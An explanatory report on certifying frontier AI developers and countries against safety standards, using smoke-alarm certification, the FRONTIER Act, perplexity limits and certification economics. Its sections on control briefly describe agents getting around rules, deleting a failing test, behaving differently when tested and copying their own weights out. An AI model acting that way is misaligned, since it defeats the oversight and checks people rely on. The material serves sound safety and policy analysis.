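# Certifying AI Developers and National AI Systems Against Safety Standards

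## What certification is and what it can cover

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that a product, service or organization meets a standard. A standard is a written set of requirements specific enough to check against. Makers of electrical goods have sought such certificates for more than a century, but AI companies began seeking them only in the last few years.

Governments, researchers and some AI companies are now discussing certification as a way to show that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, keep the risk of a catastrophe under control. Some proposals would also certify whole countries. On December 6, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end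 of the month. A company that hires an auditor is still several steps away from being certified.

### How a smoke alarm earns its mark

The North American standard for household smoke alarms is UL 217, first published in the 1970s. It is revised by a technical committee whose members include fire-safety specialists, alarm makers, code authorities, testing organizations and consumers. Heizman and Michael, in *UL 217, Standard for Smoke Alarms Published with New Technical Requirements*, attribute the recent editions to the plastics and foams now common in homes, which catch fire quickly and can give off smoke particles too small for older alarms to detect. UL Solutions, a testing and certification company, began researching such smoke in 2006 with the Fire Protection Research Foundation, and the committee based its new requirements on the results.

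The eighth edition added one smoldering and one flaming fire of polyurethane foam, a common furniture filling. It also added a test with cooking smoke, which should not set off the alarm, because people who tire of false alarms take the batteries out. In the ninth edition, the laboratory runs a cooking test and a foam fire back to back to see whether the alarm can distinguish between them.

An alarm maker that wants a certificate takes its product to a certification company, such as UL Solutions or its competitor Intertek. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the two main international standards bodies publish for this trade, defines the steps. Someone selects samples and tests them. Someone then reviews whether the selection and testing were adequate, and decides whether the results show that the product meets the requirements. The company issues its statement only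 after that, and for an alarm the statement is a mark on the product.

Certifiers also have to be checked, and accreditors do this. UL Solutions lists two for its North American certification bodies, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) and the Standards Council of Canada. They use another standard, ISO/IEC 17065, to assess whether UL Solutions is competent, impartial and consistent when it certifies products. They do not accredit the products themselves, such as smoke alarms. The chain of checks ends with the accreditor, whose authority may come from a government, from contracts or, as ISO/IEC allow, from market acceptance alone.

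UL Solutions keeps checking a product after certifying it. Its *Follow-Up Services* describes factory inspections to confirm that the alarms being made match the one that passed in the laboratory. Under the contract for these inspections, UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2023), inspectors may enter a factory unannounced whenever it is running, read the production records, and take samples from the factory or from a shop. If an alarm fails, UL Solutions can order the maker to correct the fault, remove the mark or stop selling the product, and the maker can appeal.

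An unchanged alarm can also lose its mark, because the committee keeps revising the standard. Intertek's *Standards Update Notice* (2025) told every client with a UL 217 certificate that its alarms need a full new evaluation against the tenth edition before November 17, 2027. In a notice on a smaller revision, Intertek explained that its accreditation requires it to recheck its files, and that it will withdraw any report still out of date on January 14, 2029.

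Makers accept all this largely because they have to. The American fire alarm code refers to UL 217, and new or renovated buildings with sleeping areas must have alarms certified to it. But the mark does not shift the blame if an alarm fails, because the contract leaves the maker responsible for design, manufacture and testing, and describes the inspections as a supplement to the maker's own quality control.

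### Who does the checking

Specialists call the whole activity conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC define as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Specialists classify it by who performs it.

In first-party assessment, an organization checks itself or its own product. In second-party assessment, the checker has an interest in using what it checks, as a bank does when it examines a chatbot it is about to buy. In third-party assessment, the checker is independent of the provider and has no such interest. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, makes much the same division for AI, between firms that develop systems, firms that deploy them and outside assurance providers. It counted over 524 companies in the UK market for AI assurance, of which outside providers were a relatively small part.

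Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an outside consultant who works on a company's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party assessment. A developer that pays external experts to attack its model, chooses what they attack and decides what they may publish has therefore assessed itself. The definitions also count regulators, when they act for consumers and the public, among the bodies that represent users, so government testing is not automatically third-party assessment.

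Independence and impartiality also differ. An assessor is independent if the company cannot control it, and impartial if it is objective about the outcome. An assessor with no ownership ties to the company may still be less objective because it hopes to be hired again.

### Certificates, tests, audits, licenses and declarations

People who write about AI use these words loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats third-party assessment as a family of practices in which outsiders "assess, evaluate, audit, or verify" a model or system. These practices differ in what a reader may conclude from their results.

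A test uses a set procedure to determine some characteristic of the thing tested. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, test some frontier models before release. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that this testing found safety problems that the developers then dealt with before the models came out. Such tests are useful, but a result counts as a pass or a fail only if someone has written down beforehand what result is good enough.

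An audit gathers information about a thing and judges how far it meets stated requirements. A New York City law passed in 2021 bars employers from using an automated tool for employment decisions unless it has had an independent bias audit within one year of its use, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025). An audit can be done well even if it finds many failures. An audit needs requirements to measure against, and ISO/IEC have these fixed before the audit starts. The six companies in the December agreement plan to hire their auditors by December 31, but according to Stan, their dates for control standards fall in January.

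A license is permission from a public authority. For example, companies need a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless cars on public roads, and the department suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023. By contrast, a company can operate without a certificate unless a law or a customer's contract requires one. Laws often require certification, including American fire codes for alarms and, in a different form, the European Union's AI Act for some high-risk systems.

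A declaration is a company's own statement that it has met the requirements. The nearest equivalent at a frontier developer is the system card, in which the company describes a new model's behavior and risks and often concludes that the model is fit for release. A promise is weaker than a declaration because it concerns what the company will do later. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not done so. Outsiders can notice a missing document much more easily than a false one.

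A certificate is issued by an independent body, whereas a declaration is issued by the company itself. Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage their AI work. The chain of bodies is the same as for the alarm. International committees wrote the standard, the assessor Schellman issued the certificate, and ANAB, which also accredits UL Solutions, had accredited Schellman. Accreditors may now compete in this market too, since BSI (2026), a British certifier, advertises accreditation for the same standard from American, British and Dutch bodies. Certified companies also have follow-up audits. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained its certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later, with no findings.

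What a certificate can establish depends on the kind of claim it covers. The ISO/IEC vocabulary distinguishes verification, which confirms that a claim about the past is true, from validation, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. Writers on AI rarely keep the two terms apart. An assessor can verify the claim "We ran these tests before release." But much of what the public wants to know about AI concerns future behavior, and an assessor can at most validate a claim such as "This model will not help anyone build a weapon."

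### What a certificate can cover

ISO/IEC use the word "object" for whatever the requirements apply to, such as products, processes, services, data, designs, claims, persons, or organizations. Three kinds of object matter in AI.

One thing a certificate can cover is an AI system. In March 2026 UL Solutions (2026) issued what it called the world's first certificates under UL 3115, its document on the safety of AI-based products. The certificates went to a Qcells AI agent that helps manage energy in data centers and an Omniconn platform that runs smart buildings, neither of which is a frontier model. UL 3115 is an "outline of investigation", which SecurityInfoWatch's *UL Solutions Unveils New Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* explains as a framework for products not yet covered by an established standard.

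Another is the organization that develops the system. Anthropic's and Amazon's certificates are of this kind, although a certificate for an organization seldom covers everything the organization does. Amazon's lists four services. ISO/IEC call what a certificate covers the scope of attestation, and it is the first thing to look for on any certificate. Brundage and colleagues argue that assessors of frontier developers should look at the company as a whole, because risk also comes from its computing hardware and governance, and because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer, for example if someone steals it.

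Certification can also cover a country's oversight of AI. Under jurisdictional certification, an international body would check a country's rules and enforcement against a common standard and certify the country rather than each firm in it.

An AI system can qualify for certification even when its developer and country do not. For example, a hypothetical developer called Tarn, based in a country with no AI law, submits a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms. The assessor certifies the chatbot because it is accurate, refuses dangerous requests and passes every test. The assessor refuses to certify Tarn because it keeps its most capable unreleased model on a badly protected server and nobody there has the authority to stop a launch. The country isn't certified either, since it has no AI rules to examine.

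A year later, the country still has no law, but Tarn has fixed its own problems by securing the server and letting a safety officer veto any release. Its staff then discover that its next model gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent. They record the problem and keep the model off the market while they work on it. An assessor could now certify Tarn as an organization, partly because of how its staff handled the problem, but would have to refuse to certify the model.

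Then the country passes a law and hires inspectors who understand the technology. By then Tarn, under new owners, has dismissed its safety officer and put the bad model on sale. The inspectors find out within days, order the model off the market and fine the company. An international body might reasonably certify the country for catching Tarn, but any competent assessor would refuse to certify either Tarn or its model.

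A customer who wants to know about one chatbot learns little from a certificate for its maker's management. Likewise, a certificate for the chatbot gives little information to a neighboring government that worries about stolen models.

### The argument for certification

Supporters of certification want it to give developers and governments a reason to meet a safety standard, and to give everyone else a reason to believe that they have met it. Certification can do both only if five things are true.

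1. The standard requires what safety needs.
2. The certificate is worth more than it costs to earn.
3. An assessor can tell whether the applicant meets the requirements.
4. The assessor reports what it finds.
5. The finding stays true after the assessor issues the certificate.

The applicant may be a developer or a government. Any one of the five premises can fail while the others hold, and each failure causes different damage.

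If a standard omits something that safety requires, an accurate certificate does not establish safety. Before the eighth edition of UL 217, for example, a smoke alarm could legitimately pass every test in the standard and still be slow to react to a smoldering sofa, because no test used polyurethane foam. Such gaps also misdirect effort, since an applicant with a limited budget will address the hazards in the standard before those outside it.

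If the burdens of certification outweigh its benefits, few developers will apply, and those who do will mostly be the ones who would have met the requirements anyway. The burdens include the assessor's fees, staff time, delay, the exposure of trade secrets and, usually the largest, the changes needed to pass. The benefits can come from customers, insurers or investors. Where the law requires a certificate, its value depends on what the authorities will actually do to a company without one. Brundage and colleagues point out that when only some developers take part, the careful ones bear the expense and the public remains exposed to the rest.

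If assessors cannot tell whether an applicant meets the requirements, the certificate carries no information. Suppose that half of all developers are safe, and that an assessor passes 90 percent of the safe ones and 10 percent of the unsafe ones. A certified developer then has a 90 percent chance of being safe. If the assessor instead passes 60 percent of the unsafe ones, that chance drops to 60 percent, which is not much better than the 50 percent chance for developers overall.

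Incentives suffer as well. Let *V* be the value of holding the certificate and *C* the extra cost of truly meeting the requirements, compared with merely applying. Let *p* be the chance that a developer who meets them gets the certificate, and *q* the chance that one who does not gets it all the same. Meeting the requirements pays only if

*V* × (*p* − *q*) > *C*.

With *p* at 90 percent and *q* at 10 percent, the certificate has to be worth 1.25 times the cost. With *q* at 60 percent, it has to be worth more than three times the cost. If *p* and *q* are equal, no value is high enough, and making the certificate more valuable only attracts more applicants who have changed nothing. The second premise therefore depends on the third, because even a valuable certificate can give nobody a reason to be safe.

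If the assessor finds a failure and does not report it, *q* rises in the same way, but better tests would not help, because the assessor already knows about the failure. The obvious pressure to stay silent is financial. Alarm makers pay UL Solutions for the inspections that could lose them their mark, and most certification works on similar terms. For countries, the pressure may be diplomatic, since refusing certification would offend a government.

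A certificate becomes misleading if its finding stops being true, even if it was correct when issued. A smoke alarm stays more or less the same for the ten years it is allowed to be in use, so inspectors can concentrate on the factory. But a developer can change a model, or the software around it, without renaming the product, and users can start using it in ways that no assessor considered. A government can keep its AI law in force but cut the budget for inspectors a week after being certified.

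## What a safety standard for AI would have to require

The committee behind UL 217, the smoke alarm standard, could write a burning-foam test because researchers had already burned foam and measured the smoke. A committee writing a safety standard for frontier AI has no such experiments. Nobody has seen the catastrophes that the standard should prevent, so nobody knows what to measure to detect them early.

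### Procedures, test results and harm

A process standard requires a company to follow certain procedures, such as inspecting every batch of smoke alarms it makes. A performance standard requires a product to reach a set result in a set test. A smoke alarm, for example, might have to sound before smoke reaches a certain density. An outcome standard requires actual harm to stay below a set level, which for smoke alarms would be measured by how many people die in homes that have them.

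Meeting one of these proves little about the others. A factory can carefully inspect every batch of a badly designed alarm. An alarm that passed its laboratory tests can hang in a kitchen without a battery. A street can have no fire deaths because it had no fires, whether or not its alarms work.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that certificates for AI should rest on outcomes. It objects that most assessment today measures only outputs, meaning benchmark scores, refusal rates and other results from controlled settings. A system's effect on people also depends on who uses it, for what purpose and under whose supervision, and a test of the model alone measures none of that. The paper compares AI to cars, which people trust because of how they perform, and whose accidents are recorded for as long as a car model is on the road.

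An outcome standard works well for frequent harms but badly for catastrophes. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice to one user in 500, an assessor can count the cases within weeks. But when an event has not happened in *n* comparable years of operation, statisticians can be 95 percent confident only that its yearly probability is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model has less than a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, its developer would need about 3,000 years of incident-free operation by comparable models, and running ten models for a year provides only ten of those years.

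Performance tests give results sooner, but someone has to decide how to score them and what score is acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refuses a test task, the tester cannot tell whether it could have done it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which risks overestimating the danger but avoids missing it. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 50 and fails at 20. It scores 80 percent by OpenAI's rule and 30 percent if refusals count as failures, so a limit of 50 percent would stop the model only under OpenAI's rule.

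Governments have only begun to agree on how to evaluate AI. An international network of ten members, mostly national AI institutes, completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### What existing documents require

ISO/IEC 42001, under which Anthropic and Amazon are certified, is a process standard. A company must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI and its effects on individuals and society, treat the risks it finds, audit itself and have its management review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, some of which the company may leave out if it gives reasons. The company also sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, so two companies could hold the same certificate even if one accepts a risk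 a hundred times larger than the other would.

ISO/IEC 42006, the companion to ISO/IEC 42001 for certification bodies, covers what their auditors must know about AI and how they should plan an audit, including how much time to allow. A better-trained auditor is more likely to notice that a company has ignored its own criteria, but still has little ground to refuse a certificate just because those criteria are lax.

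The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting standards to accompany the EU's AI Act, covering subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. These standards concern high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, rather than frontier models as such. The Act itself comes closer to a performance standard than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. But providers choose the thresholds themselves, and the thresholds only have to suit the system's purpose. A single accuracy figure could hardly suit both a hiring tool and the software that controls a gas supply.

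Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A signatory has to define measurable levels of risk, decide which it will accept, justify the decision, and hold back a model whose risk is unacceptable. As Martino Lena points out, the Code does not specify what counts as an adequate justification, so a company can comply while disclosing little.

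Several companies were already setting such levels for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve with published safety policies and describes how they use capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help develop biological weapons or to replicate without human help. These thresholds resemble performance standards, except that the company chooses both the test and the pass mark and can change either.

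Two government documents from October 2026 deal with dangers that arise inside AI companies before release. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity, lists ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable agents. Agents are AI systems that pursue a goal on their own. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, securing the monitoring tools, and verifying containment before restarting an agent after an incident.

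The other document is the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The British institute writes that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It sets out the new practices and controls it considers most urgent, but does not want to make any of them compulsory. It hopes developers will help establish good practice, which could later inform formal standards.

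### Benefits that outweigh catastrophe

None of these documents contains a common limit on catastrophic risk. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, comes closer. Federally licensed assessors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), would judge whether the largest developers achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of both.

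A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute materially, by helping to create a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. On the most natural reading, a model passes if

*B* > *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + …

where *B* is the expected benefit, each *p* is the probability of one kind of catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and each *h* is the harm it would do. The assessor also needs a way to compare the two sides, since the benefits will mostly be in dollars and the harms mostly in lives.

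US agencies already put a dollar value on preventing a death when they weigh regulations, and $10 million is a round number close to theirs. The benefits are harder to estimate. A developer can forecast revenue, but users also benefit, and the bill does not specify whether to count all of a model's benefits or only those beyond what rival models offer. If customers could immediately switch to a model almost as good, the second amount might be a tiny fraction of the first. Analysts can describe catastrophe scenarios and estimate their death tolls, but nobody knows how likely they are.

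Suppose a model brings $20 billion in benefits a year, and the only possible catastrophe would kill 10,000 people. At $10 million per life, the harm is $100 billion, so the model passes as long as the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 20 percent. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the limit falls to 0.2 percent. If it would kill 60, the harm is $600 million, and the model passes even if it is certain to cause one every year.

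Few people would accept a 20 percent yearly chance of 10,000 deaths, however much the model earned. The test allows this because it compares totals, so a more profitable model is allowed to be more dangerous. It also doesn't require cheap precautions. If a $10 million safeguard would halve the risk, a model whose benefits already exceed the risk passes without it. British workplace safety law, by contrast, requires an employer to keep reducing a risk until further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

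The test has some merit, though. A standard that allowed no catastrophic risk would probably forbid every frontier model, including one that might find new medicines, and Congress could not easily update a number set in statute. The FRONTIER Act leaves the details to others. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for assessments, each IVO applicant would submit its own benchmarks and metrics for approval, and each developer would identify risk thresholds in its own published framework.

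Without the probabilities, an IVO would most likely list the safeguards it considers sufficient and check for those. The bill's outcome standard would then work as a process or performance standard, and two IVOs could have different lists. The bill's separate yearly audit of whether a developer complies with its own framework doesn't require the probabilities.

### Two requirements, from wording to pass mark

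Some requirements in a bill are much harder than others to turn into a test that someone can fail. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's framework has to cover how the developer secures nonpublic model weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer". Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The bill also lists "evading control" among the routes to catastrophe. A standard could turn either concern into a requirement of any of the three kinds.

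| Kind of standard | Protecting weights from theft | Keeping a model under control |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The developer has a security plan and reviews who can reach the weights. | The developer monitors its agents and has a procedure for stopping them. |
| Performance | Hired attackers, with a set budget and deadline, fail to copy the weights. | The monitor catches a set share of planted attempts to get around the rules. |
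| Outcome | The yearly chance of theft is below a set figure. | The yearly chance of a serious loss of control is below a set figure. |

To set a pass mark for protecting model weights from theft, a standard first has to specify which attackers developers must be able to stop. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority. The EU's Code similarly has each signatory name the attackers its security should withstand. The standard then has to specify which copies of the weights count, including those on researchers' machines and at cloud companies.

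Assessors can test whether a developer protects its model's weights from theft. They might give professional attackers two months, a budget of $1 million and an ordinary employee's login, and fail the developer if the attackers get the weights out. A limit on outgoing data is simpler to test, because an assessor can try to exceed it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the machines that hold it can send out no more than a gigabyte a day without a person's approval, a thief needs almost three years to remove it over the network.

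If a test team spends two months trying to steal a model's weights and fails, the assessor can report that this team, with these means, did not get them. The result also suggests that many attacks requiring fewer resources are less likely to succeed. It does not show that a state would fail, since a state can spend years on the attempt and bribe staff.

For control, the first difficulty is that the bill does not define evasion. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, which usefully separates a model that breaks the rules by itself from one that somebody has hijacked. An assessor would still have to decide which actions are significant and what counts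 as an implicit policy. For example, an agent asked to make a program pass its tests might delete the one test that fails. Almost everybody would object to this, even if nobody had forbidden it.

A safety standard would also have to require a measurement of monitorability. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. An assessor could test this by planting rule violations in some agents' work and counting how many a monitor catches.

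Suppose the standard requires a monitor to catch 99 percent of agents' attempts to get around a rule. If a developer runs 10 million tasks a month and its agents make such an attempt in one task out of 10,000, the monitor would catch 990 attempts a month and miss ten. Whether ten is tolerable depends on what those agents could access. The same pass mark might be needlessly strict for agents that write marketing copy and dangerously lax for agents that help to train the next model.

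The 99 percent figure may not hold outside the test either. Planted attempts cover only what the assessor thought of, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it. The AI Security Institute warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. According to Martino Lena, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, released the model anyway with its underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept reasoning that was any harder to monitor. That is a kind of threshold, but it is based on how OpenAI's model happened to perform at the time.

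The two requirements overlap because, as *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes, a model running inside the company could try to copy its own weights out. A limit on outgoing data would slow the model as much as it would slow a human thief, but background checks on employees would not. A standard could set such a limit now, even though nobody yet has a convincing test for control as a whole.

### A limit set by perplexity

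In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a threshold based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which developers can calculate precisely. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, agree on common limits, and not cross each limit until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

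At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so better predictions give a lower perplexity. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely pieces.

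Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 but does not predict which (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea of common limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

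Perplexity has an advantage over tests for particular dangers, which find only the dangers somebody thought of. If new abilities come mainly from better prediction, as Pachocki believes, a limit on how well a model predicts would also hold back abilities nobody has foreseen.

Such a limit might apply very soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. Few standards committees could finish a revision in that time.

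The companies' figures are not comparable yet. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 800, but one divides it into 1,000 pieces and the other into 1,250. Their average losses per piece are 0.80 and 0.64, so only the second is below a limit of 0.70. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this. But each company also uses its own private code as the test text, so an assessor would need a common text that no company had used in training.

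On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised more basic objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own losses and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push developers toward more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, developers reward a model for good results on tasks. The loss that Pachocki would limit does not depend on this stage. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives an example from Kaplan's figures, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability.

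A developer close to the limit would want its model to predict badly, whereas applicants usually want a good score. It might game the standard by, for instance, leaving some kinds of code out of the first stage of training and teaching them in the second.

Pachocki anticipated part of this by proposing limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". It is harder to define the milestone that would allow a developer to continue. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning, but nobody has said how good that successor would have to be. A developer could therefore measure its model's capability precisely without having a comparable measure of whether its safeguards are adequate.

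### The case for certifying procedures

Nobody can yet justify a numerical limit on catastrophic risk, so there is a good case for a standard that focuses on procedures. An assessor can already check whether a developer monitors its AI agents and who has the authority to stop a release. A limit set too early can falsely reassure the public if it is too lax, or block useful models without making anyone safer if it is too strict.

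Procedures also produce records that standards writers could later use to set a threshold. If every developer logged control incidents under the American agencies' definition, standards writers would know within a few years how often these incidents happen and how they end. The British institute likewise plans to start with good practice and move to formal standards later.

Critics reply that process standards only certify paperwork. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite the researcher Buijsman, who argues that a description of the steps a company took does not reveal their outcome. They fear that companies will do no more than the standard requires, since a company that did more could not prove it and would gain nothing from it. They also point out that companies can quietly cut back their internal safeguards. Meta disbanded its responsible AI team, for example, and Microsoft eliminated its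 ethics and society division.

The critics are right to object to procedures that a developer can satisfy whatever the result. A developer required to "assess the risk of theft", for example, can comply with a bad assessment. The critics have a weaker case against procedures that commit the developer in advance. A standard could require the developer to write down before each test what result would stop the release and who would stop it, and to give this to the assessor. The developer would still choose the threshold, but would have to do so before seeing the score.

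An assessor can also have a company carry out a procedure, as in a fire drill, instead of reading about it. For example, the assessor could arrive unannounced, tell the developer to shut down every agent it is running, and time how long that takes. Fifteen minutes might turn out to be the wrong limit, but a company that needs two days has a problem even if its paperwork is in order.

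## Why a developer would seek a certificate voluntarily

A developer that isn't legally required to get a certificate will seek one only if it is worth more than it costs to earn. At least two companies that train frontier models, Anthropic and Amazon, have voluntarily obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. But ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk. A certificate that required a developer to protect its model weights from professional thieves would cost far more to earn, so developers would seek it voluntarily only if it brought them much larger benefits.

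### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. His example was used cars. Suppose half the used cars in a town are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are bad cars, or "lemons", worth $4,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay about $7,000. If the owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they keep their cars. Buyers then notice that only lemons are for sale, and the price falls to $4,000. The good cars stay unsold, although buyers would have paid $9,000 for a car they knew was good.

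Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that AI is such a market. One company pays for safety teams, ethics boards and experts who attack its models, while another only uses the same marketing language. Buyers can't tell them apart and discount both companies' claims, so the careful company has higher costs and cannot charge more.

According to the paper, a careful company gets little credit for publishing what it does if nobody has verified it, and disclosure puts an honest company at a disadvantage to one that stays silent. A company that documents its model's weaknesses gives a list of them to regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it. In court, a risk that the company wrote down and then ignored can do more damage than one it never acknowledged.

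A certificate can separate good sellers from bad ones if the bad ones are less likely to get it. A mechanic might charge $100 to inspect a car and certify only good ones. Owners of good cars will pay because the certificate raises the price of their car by thousands of dollars, but owners of lemons won't pay for an almost certain refusal. Buyers can then trust the certified cars and infer that an uncertified one is probably a lemon. But if the mechanic passes most lemons, their owners will pay for an inspection too.

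### When unsafe developers apply

Suppose an AI safety certificate is worth $50 million to a developer, and applying costs $5 million in fees and staff time. If assessors catch a share *c* of unsafe applicants, an unsafe developer that applies without changing anything gains on average

(1 − *c*) × $50 million − $5 million.

The developer gains by applying unless assessors catch more than 90 percent of unsafe applicants. If they catch 60 percent, it can expect to gain $15 million.

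Suppose 100 developers apply, half of them unsafe, and every safe one passes. The assessors catch 30 of the 50 unsafe developers and certify the other 20. Of the 70 certified developers, 50 are safe, or about 71 percent. A customer who chooses a certified developer is more likely to get a safe one than a customer who chooses at random from all the applicants, but 20 of the 70 certificates are wrong.

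The catch rate also limits how much a developer will spend on becoming safe. At a catch rate of 60 percent, becoming safe raises an unsafe developer's chances of certification by 60 percentage points, which is worth $30 million. The developer would therefore spend $20 million on improvements but not $40 million. Even with perfect assessors, a developer would not spend $200 million on security to get this certificate, because the certificate is worth only $50 million.

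A developer that is refused a certificate may also try another assessor. If five assessors each catch 60 percent of unsafe developers, and their mistakes are unrelated, an unsafe developer that visits all five has a 92 percent chance of passing at least once. Real assessors would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, though still well above 40 percent.

A scheme can discourage unsafe developers from applying, without improving its tests, by making refusal expensive. If the assessor publishes its refusals, and a refusal costs a developer $25 million in lost business, an unsafe developer with a 60 percent chance of refusal no longer expects to gain by applying. A safe developer with a 10 percent chance of being refused by mistake still expects to gain $37.5 million. But developers can choose among voluntary schemes, and an unsafe one would choose a scheme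 that keeps its refusals private.

### Privacy seals and pollution certificates

TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed on their registration and checkout pages to reassure visitors about privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether the sites deserved them. He used data from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in every web form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered, then scanned for spyware.

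Of 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 percent) were untrustworthy, compared with 13,148 (2.5 percent) of the 528,457 sites without one. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and whether they were commercial, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have the seal, so a well-informed visitor should have trusted a site less after seeing it.

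TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. According to Edelman, it had revoked two certificates in ten years. He also reported that it had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not concluded that any of them required a member to change its practices. TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes before it was certified.

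Edelman and TRUSTe could both be right. Edelman measured which sites had the seal, and those sites might have been even worse without the changes that TRUSTe demanded. TRUSTe's rules allowed some of the conduct that SiteAdvisor penalized, such as sending people hundreds of emails a week. The standard therefore omitted some of what visitors cared about, and stricter checks against it would not have caught that conduct.

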